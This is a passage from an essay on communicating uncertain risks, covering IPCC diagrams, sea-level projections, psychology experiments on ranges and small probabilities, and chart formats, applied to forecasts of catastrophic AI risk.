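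The IPCC has never merged the five bars or ranked them by importance, because it regards deciding what counts as dangerous as a value judgement for governments. Governments promised in a treaty to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, but they didn't define the word. At 2°C of warming, the bar for threatened systems is already purple, while the bar for singular events is still changing from yellow to red. A country whose people live on a coral atoll and a country worried mainly about its economy could accept every colour in the diagram and still choose different limits. If the IPCC averaged the bars, it would be making that choice for them without telling them.

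A summary loses little when the bars agree. Future Earth quotes the panel's 2014 report, which described risks as high to very high "in all reasons for concern" at 4°C or more. A single sentence can cover all five bars at that level, but not at 2°C.

Readers may not notice some of the diagram's limits. Each bar shows the risk if the world reaches a certain temperature, not the chance of reaching it. Each colour combines probability with severity, so a purple patch could represent a nearly certain harm or a disaster that is only possible. The experiments by Budescu and by Juanchich tested phrases, so they don't show whether people read the colours correctly.

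An AI version of the diagram would need a variable for the vertical axis. Temperature works because it drives all five climate risks and anyone can measure it in the same units. The nearest equivalent might be a general index of AI ability, but two models with the same score can differ greatly in how well they hack computers or design proteins.

### Two metres by 2100

Ice sheets are one source of the large-scale singular events in the fifth bar, and they also made future sea level difficult for the panel to describe. In the first part of its Sixth Assessment Report, published in 2021, the panel's central estimate was that if greenhouse gas emissions were very high, average sea level would be 0.77 metres higher in 2100 than around 2000. The "likely" range was 0.63 to 1.01 metres.

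"Likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent, so the chance that the true figure will fall outside the range could be as high as one in three. Treating 1.01 metres as the worst case is therefore a mistake. The range also leaves out some of the behaviour of the Antarctic ice sheet, because it covers only processes that the panel thought it understood reasonably well.

Much of the West Antarctic ice rests on rock below sea level, and floating shelves of ice at its edge slow its flow into the ocean. If warm water and air destroyed the shelves, the ice behind them would flow faster. Some scientists think losing the shelves could also expose cliffs so tall that they would collapse under their own weight, exposing taller cliffs behind them. Others doubt that the cliffs would collapse quickly, and nobody has observed this process on the scale of an ice sheet.

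The panel wrote that because of these processes it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100, or 5 metres by 2150, if emissions were very high, though it had low confidence in both figures. In its 2013 report the panel had also warned that part of the Antarctic ice sheet might collapse, but it had medium confidence that this would add no more than several tenths of a metre during the century.

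The main sea-level chart in the 2021 summary for policymakers shows a solid line for each emissions scenario and, well above them, a dashed line for a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline" under very high emissions. The dashed line follows the 83rd percentile of a set of projections that include the unstable ice. About one in six of those projections is therefore higher than the dashed line, although its position at the top of the chart makes it look like a maximum.

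The label "low-likelihood" is also confusing, because the IPCC's glossary applies it to outcomes whose probability is "not well known" as well as to those whose probability is small. Most people would take it to mean that scientists had worked out the probability and found it to be small, but the main difficulty with the ice sheets is that the probability is not well known. The distinction between likelihood and confidence matters a great deal here, because a reader could easily conclude that the panel had given the 2-metre rise a low probability when it did not know enough to give one.

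Giving the 2-metre figure more prominence would most help people planning expensive, long-lasting structures that are hard to move. An engineer choosing a site for a nuclear power station needs to know what could happen by 2100 and beyond, and a mistake of one metre could be ruinous. Flood damage can also rise steeply once water overtops a defence, so the improbable outcomes may account for much of the expected harm. A summary that gave only the median and the likely range would leave those outcomes out.

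On the other hand, the 2-metre figure combines a very high emissions scenario, which many researchers now consider improbable, with a disputed theory about unstable ice cliffs. Newspapers could easily report "cannot rule out" as "scientists predict". A town that built every promenade for a 2-metre rise would waste money that could have protected more people elsewhere. If later research showed that the ice cliffs were stable, critics could accuse the panel of raising a false alarm.

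The panel's compromise seems right in substance. It kept the high outcome out of the likely range, but showed it in the same chart and gave a number for it in the summary. But most readers would have learned more from "We do not know how probable this is, and planners with a low tolerance for risk should consider it" than from "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline". The IPCC has no record of collapsing ice sheets comparable to the record of past storms and forecast errors that lets the National Hurricane Center attach a probability to the depths on its storm-surge map.

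### Trust in scientists who admit what they don't know

Scientists may hesitate to mention outcomes like these because they expect the public to trust them less. Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists’ predictions*. They gave a representative sample of Americans different versions of a prediction about sea-level rise. A control group read only the most likely amount. Others also read the worst case, or both the best and worst cases, such as a rise of "as little as 1 foot, or as much as 4 feet". Some of those who read both cases also read that nobody could predict the full damage from rising seas, because it would depend on hurricanes and other storms.

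People who read both the best and the worst case trusted the scientists more than the control group did, and were more willing to accept their message. Adding only the worst case had no such benefit. The effects were modest; one difference from the control group was 4.9 percentage points. The pattern held regardless of education or political party. The study did not test whether people understood the prediction better.

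The admission about storms removed the benefit. Howe and colleagues summarize the result as "trust declines", which may overstate the harm. In a press release that PreventionWeb reproduced, the researchers wrote that the gains "may be nullified", which suggests that trust fell back towards the level of the control group. If so, the scientists who made the fullest admission were not trusted much less than those who had admitted nothing.

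A journalist who quotes only "scientists cannot rule out 2 metres" gives readers something similar to the version with the worst case alone, which did not increase trust. Adding that the rise could be as little as 0.63 metres would bring it closer to the version with both a best and a worst case, which did increase trust, although the IPCC's figures are not a true best and worst case.

Based on the results, Howe suggested that scientists could emphasise uncertainty with predictable bounds and avoid overwhelming the public with factors they can't quantify (Stanford University, 2019). This is reasonable if the aim is to be believed. *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, a post about the study, has that aim in its title, though it also advises scientists to weigh the pros and cons of each kind of disclosure.

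The advice is harder to defend if the aim is to inform. Much of the danger from higher seas comes from storms that push the water further inland, so a range of 1 to 4 feet leaves out something people on the coast need to know. The Iraq dossier was also more convincing without its warnings. Howe and colleagues tested one way of admitting that the damage was unpredictable, and other wordings might reduce trust less. For example, scientists could say which parts of the forecast they are sure of, give the height the water reached in a past storm, and explain that the same storm would push water further inland if the sea were higher.

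## What people take from a best estimate and a range

When researchers have shown people a range, many settled on the middle, but a sizeable minority took one end as the truth, more often the worse end. So the common claim that the public hears only the central estimate isn't true of everyone. The centre line on a hurricane map may draw attention away from the cone around it. Journalists also often print a survey's median and nothing else, but that isn't evidence that readers ignore ranges, because those readers never saw one. Howe and colleagues found that people trusted scientists more after reading both a best and a worst case, but we can't infer from greater trust which of the numbers people took away.

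A range can describe probabilities, such as "between one in ten million and one in 100,000" for a single kind of harm like cancer, or outcomes, such as "between 100 and 2,400 cases". The highest forecast on the AIRO dashboard gives a higher probability of an AI catastrophe than the other forecasts do, but it doesn't imply that the catastrophe would be larger. The top of a range of probabilities is different from a tail outcome, although both can sound like "the worst case".

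### When two studies disagree

Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1991), in *Communication of Ambiguous Risk Information*, surveyed 646 people recruited at a shopping mall in Greensboro, North Carolina. Each person imagined having to move to one of two areas. In Area A, pollution caused a nerve disease, and two scientific studies disagreed about how often. In Area B, the risk was known exactly. A computer adjusted the risk in Area B until the person thought the two areas were equally bad. Area B's final risk was the single figure the person treated as equivalent to the two conflicting estimates.

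When the studies put the risk at 150 and 200 cases per million, the median answer was 175, the midpoint. The researchers then widened the gap to 110 and 240, which have the same midpoint. They varied the order of the two figures and told some people which study was newer.

| Figures, in the order shown | Second study described as newer? | Median answer | Mean answer | People who answered 110 | People who answered 240 |
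|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110, then 240 | No | 180 | 191 | 0 of 58 | 13 of 58 |
| 110, then 240 | Yes | 185 | 197 | 0 of 94 | 23 of 94 |
| 240, then 110 | No | 175 | 170 | 4 of 29 | 1 of 29 |
| 240, then 110 | Yes | 175 | 159 | 18 of 74 | 0 of 74 |

Every median is within ten cases of the midpoint, so the typical person roughly averaged the two studies. But about a quarter of the people who read that a newer study had found 240 answered 240, as if there were no older study. A similar share answered 110 when the newer study had found 110. They may have had a good reason, since newer studies often use better methods. The 13 people who chose 240 without knowing the dates are harder to defend, because hardly anyone chose 240 when it was presented first.

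The same researchers also tested lopsided ranges, using a fatal cancer. Everyone read that the average risk across the studies was 130 cases per million. Some people were told that the studies ran from 105 to 135, and their mean answer was almost exactly 130. The mean answer was significantly higher among those given a range of 125 to 155, although that range was equally wide. Viscusi and colleagues concluded that fear of the worst case mattered more than dislike of uncertainty in general. In later research, Viscusi again found that people gave too much weight to the higher of two assessments, particularly when experts disagreed. Smokers were more likely than non-smokers to average the two.

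If these results carry over to AI, a journalist reporting the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration between worried and sceptical forecasters might alarm readers more by ending with the worried group's 20 per cent than with the sceptics' 0.12 per cent.

### Readers who believe the highest number

*Public Response to Uncertainty in Environmental Risk Estimates* (Johnson and Slovic, 2003) summarised several surveys about pollution. The respondents were 949 volunteers from Eugene, Oregon, most of them young and well educated, and 213 people who lived within a mile of a factory in New Jersey. They read invented scenarios, one of which gave the added cancer risk from pollution as one in a million. Another gave the same estimate but added that the true risk could be as low as one in ten million or as high as one in 100,000.

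About half of the Oregon respondents said they would believe that the highest number "is the correct one". Later researchers have cited this work as evidence that people find the upper limit the most reliable figure. But when Johnson and Slovic asked people to estimate the community's risk themselves, only 14 per cent gave a figure at or above the upper limit. People apparently agree with a suspicious statement about official figures more readily than they act on that suspicion when choosing a number.

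Leaning towards the top of this range is also partly justified. If the true risk were equally likely to be one in ten million, one in a million or one in 100,000, the average would be 3.7 in a million, nearly four times the central estimate. The average is higher because the upper limit is nine in a million above the central estimate, while the lower limit is less than one in a million below it. A reader who took "one in a million, give or take a factor of ten" to mean "probably a few in a million" would have understood it well.

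Other answers suggest that distrust explains much of the attention to the highest number. Half of the Oregon respondents agreed that the government makes announcements about environmental issues only when the risk is high. Johnson and Slovic asked the New Jersey respondents why industry experts would give a range. Forty-four per cent thought the experts didn't know the true risk, 32 per cent suspected deception, and only 15 per cent mentioned problems with the data or analysis. People who think a company is hiding something may understand its range and still not believe it, and clearer wording won't change their minds.

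Giving people a range raised concern in one Oregon experiment and made no difference in two others. In New Jersey, 87 per cent of participants said they would be very concerned about living near the imaginary plant, although even the highest estimate was low by professional standards.

Wiedemann, Boerner and Freudenstein (2021), in *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification*, gave university students a text about power lines and childhood leukaemia. Some read that power lines might account for 2,400 cases worldwide, while others read that the number was between 100 and 2,400. The researchers expected the lower figure to make the risk seem smaller, but it had no effect on how large students thought the risk was, how frightening they found the text or how competent they thought the scientists were. Perhaps both groups focused on 2,400. Or perhaps the students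 didn't know whether 2,400 cases worldwide was a lot, in which case another unfamiliar number would not have helped them.

### Where people think the truth lies within a range

Readers can't tell from a range of 10 to 20 whether 15 is more likely than 19. Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues asked people whether all the values in a range were equally likely, or whether those in the middle or at the extremes were more likely. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019), written for the European Food Safety Authority, summarises the results. Most people were split fairly evenly between equally likely and the middle, and those who were better with numbers more often chose the middle. Between 8 and 12 per cent, depending on the risk, chose the extremes. Adding a best estimate and a confidence level made people less likely to choose either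 equally likely or the extremes.

In later experiments by the same team, people's political and social views influenced which part of a range they thought was most likely. A graph showing that the middle values were more likely reduced this effect. An AI risk forecast that gave only a range would leave similar room for interpretation. A reader who disliked regulation could settle on the low end, and a worried reader on the high end, without misquoting the forecast.

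Smithson, Priest and colleagues (2019), in *Ambiguity and Conflict Aversion When Uncertainty Is in the Outcomes*, asked people for their own best estimates in a setting with no danger. The 470 North American participants imagined running a gallery that had inherited collections of 20 artworks, some of them fakes. Two experts had examined each collection. Sometimes the experts agreed that, say, 10 works were genuine. Sometimes they were unsure and said that between 8 and 12 were, or they disagreed, with one saying 8 and the other 12. Some participants saw these totals, while others saw the experts' verdict on every work.

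When the experts agreed on a number, 72 per cent of the estimates based on totals matched it. When the experts were unsure or disagreed, the estimates clustered at the midpoint of the range, at its lower end and halfway between the two. The lower end is the pessimistic one because it means fewer genuine works.

| What participants saw | Lower end | Halfway to the midpoint | Midpoint | Any other number |
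|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totals, experts unsure | 30% | 9% | 30% | 32% |
| Totals, experts disagreed | 34% | 8% | 23% | 34% |
| Every work listed, experts unsure | 49% | 10% | 13% | 29% |
| Every work listed, experts disagreed | 44% | 9% | 12% | 35% |

In the first row, which most resembles a published forecast, as many people chose the pessimistic end as the midpoint. The average would fall between the two, where there were few answers.

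The higher figures for the lists may not mean greater pessimism. A participant who counted only the works that both experts marked "genuine" would get the lower end of the range without feeling pessimistic about the rest. Participants earned nothing for a good estimate, so some may have taken this shortcut to finish sooner.

When participants saw totals, 84 per cent of the time they preferred to hire experts who agreed over experts who were unsure, and 65 per cent of the time they preferred unsure experts to ones who contradicted each other. People tended to avoid the collections for which they had given lower estimates, but Smithson and colleagues found that this did not fully explain their preference for agreement. Participants apparently disliked uncertainty and disagreement for their own sake, and both are common among experts on AI risk.

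A range can also make people worry more without changing how large they think the risk is. Paul Han and colleagues told people their chance of getting cancer, either as one percentage or as a range. According to Hart and colleagues, the two groups thought the risk was about equally large, but those who saw a range worried more. The worry was greater among less optimistic people, and greater when the range appeared in text than in a bar chart. Blurring the ends of the bar to show that the limits were also uncertain made the chart's effect similar to the text's.

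Some estimates, like Hubinger's "more than 10 per cent", give only one limit, but readers probably don't treat them as open-ended. In experiments with climate forecasts by Sigrid Hohle and Karl Halvor Teigen, which Hart and colleagues review, most people who read such a forecast thought of a probability close to the stated limit. They also took "more than" as a sign that the forecaster thought the probability was rising, and "less than" as a sign that the forecaster thought it was falling. Red Hot Cyber's report that Hubinger's percentage "will exceed" 10 per cent resembles this misreading of "more than".

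People tend to expect a probability that has risen to keep rising, so an event with a 30 per cent chance seems less remote if its probability used to be 20 per cent than if it used to be 40 per cent. Readers of the AIRO dashboard may therefore respond as much to the direction of the latest weekly change as to the number.

### Rare outcomes, described and experienced

Learning about a risk by living with it, rather than by reading about it, can have the opposite effect on how much weight people give to rare outcomes.

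In 2004, the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and colleagues asked people to choose between pairs of gambles. In one pair, people could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. The second option is slightly worse, because it loses an average of 3.2 points. Some people read the probabilities, while others pressed buttons on a screen to sample the results of each option as often as they liked before choosing. The certain loss was chosen by 64 per cent of those who read the probabilities, but only 28 per cent of those who sampled.

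Much of the difference comes from small samples. The typical participant drew about 15 times in total, or seven or eight times from each option. Someone who draws seven times from the gamble has a 48 per cent chance (0.9 to the power of seven) of never seeing the big loss, in which case the gamble appears to carry no risk. People also gave more weight to their latest draws, which are unlikely to include a rare event.

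Ordinary life works in much the same way. If a town has a 1 per cent chance of flooding each year, about 82 per cent of people who live there for 20 years will never see a flood, and will have learned from experience that floods don't happen. The other 18 per cent may become more cautious than the odds justify, especially soon after the flood.

People know catastrophic AI risk only from descriptions, but anyone who uses a chatbot at work has daily experience of ordinary AI. Years of harmless use could make a catastrophe seem impossible, while reading a forecast could lead people to give it too much weight.

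Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated how much larger in 1992. They gave 25 graduate students choices between monetary gambles with stated probabilities and worked out how much each probability seemed to count in the students' decisions. They called this a *decision weight*. Their formula for the weight of a probability p is:

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

The exponent c controls how much the weights differ from the probabilities. If c were 1, the weights would equal the probabilities. Their estimate of c for losses was 0.69.

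For a 1 per cent chance of a loss, p is 0.01, which becomes 0.0417 when raised to the power 0.69. The chance of no loss, 0.99, becomes 0.9931 when raised to the same power. The two results add up to 1.0348, and raising that sum to the power 1/0.69 gives 1.0508. Dividing 0.0417 by 1.0508 gives 0.0397, so a 1 per cent chance counts in the decision like a chance of about 4 per cent. The same formula gives likely losses too little weight, turning 50 per cent into 45 and 99 per cent into about 94.5.

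A decision weight is different from a belief. The students could have repeated the 1 per cent correctly and still have been willing to pay as if it were 4 per cent. So you can't tell from a reader's actions alone whether they have understood a small probability.

### When the odds stop mattering

Tversky and Kahneman's formula still makes a 99 per cent chance count about 24 times as much as a 1 per cent chance. When the outcome is frightening, this difference in weight can almost vanish. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this *probability neglect*. People who feel strongly about a bad outcome think about the outcome and pay little attention to how likely it is.

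In a well-known 2001 study, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. The median answer was $1 when the chance was 1 per cent and $18 when it was 99 per cent, close to the expected losses of $0.20 and $19.80. For a painful electric shock, the median answers were $7 and $10. People would pay less than one and a half times as much to avoid a shock that was 99 times as likely. The payments were hypothetical, so they measured stated willingness to act, and they don't show that anyone had misread the percentages.

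If the prospect of extinction from AI is frightening enough, a reader may react in much the same way to a 0.3 per cent chance of it as to a 10 per cent chance. This is called probability neglect. Scientists who reduced the risk from 10 per cent to 0.3 per cent would then do little to reassure that reader. Campaigners who exaggerated the probability would also gain little, because the reader was already responding to the outcome.

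Neglecting probability is sometimes harmless. A person who wants a fire extinguisher in the kitchen doesn't need to know whether the yearly chance of a fire is one in 300 or one in 3,000. But neglecting probability becomes a problem when precautions are expensive or when a government has to choose between several dangers, because spending should then depend on the odds.

### The European Food Safety Authority's advice

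The Authority recommends giving a central estimate and a range. Hart and colleagues explain how to give them and what each is for.

A writer who gives a range should always state the probability that the true value lies inside it. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether values outside it are nearly impossible or fairly likely. The probability should appear near the range. In experiments on weather forecasts by Sonia Savelli and Susan Joslyn, people who saw a range of temperatures on a graphic, with the probability in a separate key, tended to focus on one end of the range. The researchers thought these people had mistaken the range for the day's low and high. People made this mistake much less often when the range and its probability appeared together in a sentence.

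The central estimate is meant to keep readers from focusing too much on the ends of the range. Its position also helps them see whether the range is lopsided. Hart and colleagues want writers to call it the "central" estimate and specify whether it is a mean, a median or the single most likely value. They discourage "best estimate" because "best" sounds like a recommendation and may lead people to give that number too much weight.

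Reporting a range that covers 90 or 98 per cent of the possibilities is more open, but some readers will seize on the extreme values. Reporting only the middle half gives them less extreme numbers to seize on, but critics could accuse the Authority of hiding the rest.

Hart and colleagues acknowledge that they had little evidence to guide them. In nearly all the experiments they reviewed, researchers asked people what they themselves believed after reading a forecast. Harald Ibrekk and Granger Morgan ran the only one in which people were explicitly asked what had been forecast. When people in that experiment had to find the mean on a graph of a probability distribution, they tended to point to the peak unless the mean was labeled.

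This advice is sensible for contaminated food, where the possible harm usually has a fairly clear limit. But a writer who followed it for a heavy-tailed risk could leave out the most important outcome. For the hypothetical hazard in the first section, the writer might say, "The central estimate, a median, is no deaths, and we are 90 per cent certain that there will be between 0 and 100." That sentence follows the guidance but omits the one-in-a-thousand chance of 10 million deaths. Using the mean would be worse, because a "central" estimate a hundred times higher than the top of the range would look like a misprint. A graph wouldn't help either if readers looked for the mean at the peak, which is at zero.

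For its least specialised readers, the Authority advises writers to state how certain they are of the more likely result, so a 5 per cent chance of harm becomes 95 per cent certainty of no harm. This is meant to prevent phrases such as "5 per cent certain", which could mislead people into thinking that the experts expected the harm. But if the Forecasting Research Institute presented its expert panel's 2 per cent forecast this way, it would say that experts were 98 per cent certain AI would not kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. Most people would take that accurate statement as good news, and they would have to read the more detailed version to learn why the catastrophe might happen.

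The guidance contains a partial remedy, though it was intended for another purpose. When assessors give the probability of exceeding a single value, Hart and colleagues suggest adding a second, higher value so that people don't fix on the first. For example, an assessor who gives the chance that people will consume more than the safe dose of a chemical could also give the chance that they will consume more than five times that dose. For the hypothetical hazard, severity thresholds like these would add only one sentence after the median and the range: "There is a 1 per cent chance of at least 10,000 deaths and a 0.1 per cent chance of 10 million." Hart and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested whether a second value helps.

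Some readers will remember only the 10 million from the added sentence, and if probability neglect is strong, seeing the 0.1 per cent beside it won't calm them. But most people in these experiments did not treat the worst number as the truth when they had to give their own estimate. Leaving out the catastrophe would spare a minority of readers some alarm, but it would also hide the outcome that accounts for 99 per cent of the expected deaths. For a risk like this, the sentence seems worth including even though it may alarm some people.

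### Probabilities far below 1 per cent

People sometimes look beyond the central estimate. They focus most on the middle of the range when a writer labels the central estimate and states how probable the range is. More readers shift towards the worse end when sources conflict, the alarming figure comes last, or they distrust the speaker. Readers don't consider an extreme outcome outside the range unless someone mentions it, and a frightening description may then lead them to give it more weight than its probability warrants.

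It is uncertain whether these findings hold for a forecast such as the expert panel's 0.3 per cent chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2030. Some of the experiments did involve much smaller probabilities. Viscusi and colleagues used risks of between 105 and 240 in a million, and Johnson and Slovic's central estimates ran from one in a million to one in a thousand. But these were risks of an individual falling ill, and the severity of the illness did not vary, so participants never had to consider a small probability together with outcomes ranging from a nuisance to the death of millions.

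The experiments on decision weights and probability neglect didn't test probabilities this small. The lowest probability in Tversky and Kahneman's gambles was 1 per cent, as it was in the choices about electric shocks. Their formula turns 0.3 per cent into about 1.8 per cent and one in a million into 72 in a million, but these figures are extrapolations from choices about modest sums of money. Kahneman and Tversky had warned in 1979 that people either ignore very unlikely events or give them too much weight, and a smooth curve can't represent both reactions. If half of an audience treated a 0.3 per cent chance as zero and the other half treated it as 4 per cent, the average response would be 2 per cent, which is close to the formula's prediction but far from how either half responded.

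## Percentages, odds and charts for small probabilities

People find small probabilities hard to state and to read. The Forecasting Research Institute saw this when it asked the public about human extinction in two ways. Its research director, Ezra Karger, described the results in a podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024).

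Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability, as a percentage, that humanity would go extinct by 2100. It then asked the same group again, this time giving them ten examples of known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They answered by filling in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

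| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after the examples | How many times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With eight billion people alive, the first estimate for AI implies 160 million expected deaths, while the second implies about 270 deaths. A government would spend enormous sums on prevention if it relied on the first estimate and almost nothing if it relied on the second.

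Karger thinks people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2 per cent and one in 300,000. Someone who finds extinction possible but far-fetched may write "1" or "2" because those are the smallest percentages they normally use. He recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15 per cent.

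The tiny estimates aren't necessarily better. When the Institute repeated the survey without the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest probability left on the list. They may have meant "as unlikely as anything you can name", which isn't really an estimate. The test also changed the examples and the answer format together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Separating their effects would require two more groups, one giving percentages after seeing the examples and one filling in the X without them.

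A public estimate of a 2 per cent chance of AI extinction therefore reflects the answer format as well as opinion. Pollsters can still use the same wording every year to see whether concern is rising, but they shouldn't treat the percentage itself as a considered judgement. They could give each format to half of the sample and publish both medians. The experts' percentages are open to the same doubt, because at the time of the interview the Institute had not tested experts or superforecasters. The format may have less influence on people who have thought about the subject for years, but nobody knows how much less.

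Researchers can check people's estimates for some rare events, though not for extinction. Karger described an experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, on questions with known answers, such as how often lightning kills people. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate estimates than others, but Karger was not yet sure the finding would hold up.

### Frequencies and "1 in X"

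A *frequency* expresses a probability as a count, such as "5 in 100 people". *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2021) compared frequencies with percentages in surveys of 5,520 people in Britain. In one experiment, participants imagined receiving an estimate of their risk of dying if they caught the virus, then rated that risk on a slider from "very low risk" to "very high risk", scored from 0 to 100. The table shows the differences in ratings between the two formats for risks between 1 and 20 per cent.

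| Format | A 5 per cent risk in this format | Average rating compared with percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 5% | – |
| X in 100 | 5 in 100 | About 10 points higher |
| X in 1,000 | 50 in 1,000 | About 13 points higher |
| 1 in X | 1 in 20 | About 30 points higher |

The order reversed when people estimated the risk to an imaginary patient themselves. They gave the highest estimates as percentages and the lowest as numbers out of 1,000. This makes sense if 2 per cent feels smaller than 20 in 1,000, because people then need a larger percentage to express the same sense of risk. The Institute's survey found a much larger difference in the same direction, so its list of rare events probably caused much of that difference.

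Other studies also found that frequencies make risks seem larger. In *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects*, people thought fever after a flu vaccine, or palpitations from an antidepressant, was more likely if they read the risk as a frequency than as a percentage. *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates* found that "1 in X" had a similar effect outside medicine, and suggests that readers picture the "1" as an individual person.

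Communicators can't assume that "1 in X" will always alarm people more. *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times* describes an older experiment in which most participants preferred an 8-in-100 chance of winning to the better 1-in-10 chance, apparently because eight winning chances looked better than one. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) likewise warns that "1 in 20" seems less risky than the same risk written with a larger first number, the opposite of what Freeman and colleagues found. The participants in the older experiment were comparing two gambles, whereas each person in the COVID-19 experiment saw only one format.

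A better reason to avoid "1 in X" is that a larger X means a smaller risk. The expert panel's forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100 are 1 in 333, 1 in 50 and 1 in 20 in this format, and a hurried reader may think the danger is falling. Written as 3, 20 and 50 in 1,000, the figures rise with the risk. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* advises against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators, and suggests frequencies for probabilities below 1 per cent, where percentages need decimals.

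Researchers disagree about which format people understand best. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, an article on explaining the risk of broken bones, describes frequencies as consistently easier than percentages. But Freeman and colleagues' participants rated "120 out of 1,000" slightly harder to understand than "12%" (5.5 versus 5.8 out of 7). Differences in the tasks may explain the disagreement. Frequencies help most when people must combine several probabilities, which readers of a single forecast don't need to do. For example, frequencies let people work out how many patients with a positive test actually have the disease by counting patients instead of using a formula.

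Participants in the COVID-19 research had trouble with very small percentages. In the last survey, they had to report the risk from a mock-up result that showed it both as a percentage and as a number of deaths out of 10,000. The odds of reporting the percentage correctly were about three times as high for a 2 per cent risk as for a 0.01 per cent risk. The size of the risk made no clear difference to how accurately they reported the number of deaths. Freeman and colleagues recommend using mainly percentages, with one frequency out of 10,000 for balance.

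Either format also needs a group and a period. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who design medical leaflets, recommends "Every year 10% of those with pre-diabetes will develop diabetes" over "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%". For an AI catastrophe, the period is easy to give but the group is harder. Because the catastrophe would happen to everyone or not at all, "Twenty in 1,000" has to mean 20 out of 1,000 equally likely versions of the future, not 20 out of 1,000 people. Versions of the future are stranger to picture than people, and the medical experiments don't show whether readers could do it.

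### Comparisons with familiar risks

Comparing a probability such as 0.3 per cent with something familiar might help people judge whether it is a lot, but this worked less well than expected for COVID-19. In interviews, seven of the eight people asked about a comparison with seasonal flu found it useful, but five out of six thought the risk of accidental injury was irrelevant. Seven out of eight found comparisons with hypothetical people, such as someone like themselves but without health conditions, confusing or thought they raised more questions than they answered. Yet when asked how large the risk was, interviewees rarely gave a number without prompting, and half of them described the kind of person they considered at high or low risk.

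Such vivid descriptions can influence people's judgment of a risk more than the percentage does. Freeman and colleagues deliberately gave some participants figures that didn't fit the person described. These participants, who had good reason to doubt the figures, rated a 0.1 per cent risk of death for an 85-year-old man with a heart condition and diabetes as higher than a 20 per cent risk for a healthy man of 30.

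AI risk has no obvious equivalent of the healthy 30-year-old. Lightning is a poor comparison because it kills people one at a time, and a reader who learns that two probabilities are similar may conclude that the dangers are too. A natural pandemic that kills a million people is closer to the catastrophes forecasters worry about, and past pandemics provide some evidence for estimating its probability. A writer who used this comparison would still have to say that an AI catastrophe might kill a very different number of people.

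### Icon arrays, dot plots and animated outcomes

An *icon array* is a grid of small figures, usually 100 or 1,000, with some coloured in to show how many people are affected. Because readers see both the affected and the unaffected people, they can judge the proportion without calculating it. *Animated Graphics for Comparing Two Risks* reports that icon arrays have done better than bar or pie charts in comparative studies. In *Too Worried to Judge*, an experiment on medical decisions, people rated information about breast cancer as less difficult with icons (3.0) than with written frequencies (4.1).

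Icon arrays fail when the probability is smaller than the share one icon represents. To show a 0.3 per cent chance in a grid of 100 icons, a designer must colour part of an icon, colour none, or colour a whole one and overstate the risk more than threefold. A grid of 1,000 would have three coloured icons. Showing one chance in 30 million with icons 2 millimetres square would take 120 square metres of paper.

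A *quantile dot plot* shows a range of possible outcomes instead of a single probability. The designer divides the forecast into equally likely parts and draws one dot at the middle of each. If a bus is due in about ten minutes, dots pile up around ten and thin out on either side. With 20 dots, each stands for a 5 per cent chance, so two dots before the six-minute mark mean there is about a 10 per cent chance that the bus will come by then.

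Matthew Kay and colleagues introduced quantile dotplots in 2016 and found that people's probability estimates varied slightly less with them than with a smooth curve. Two years later, Michael Fernandes and colleagues tested decisions as well as chart reading, using a game in which people chose when to leave for a bus and were rewarded for good timing. Players who saw 50 dots earned 97 per cent of the best possible average payoff, about 5 percentage points more than players given no information about uncertainty. But missing a bus is a minor harm, so players could ignore the rarest outcomes and lose little.

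The invented hazard from the first section, with its one-in-a-thousand chance of 10 million deaths, shows the trouble with rare disasters.

| Dots in the plot | No deaths | 100 deaths | 10,000 deaths | 10 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 90 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 9 | 1 |

Readers can easily count the dots in the 20-dot plot, but it leaves out the two outcomes that account for nearly all the expected deaths. The 1,000-dot plot includes those outcomes but has too many dots for readers to count, and they may mistake the single dot at 10 million for a printing error.

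Designers can also animate the possible outcomes. In a *hypothetical outcome plot*, each frame shows one outcome drawn at random from the forecast, and viewers learn how likely an outcome is from how often it appears. Jessica Hullman and colleagues compared these animations with standard statistical charts in 2015. Viewers of the animations were much more accurate at comparing two or three uncertain quantities, but for most questions about a single quantity, accuracy was about the same with every format. The number of people an AI disaster might kill is a single quantity, so the main advantage of animation may not apply.

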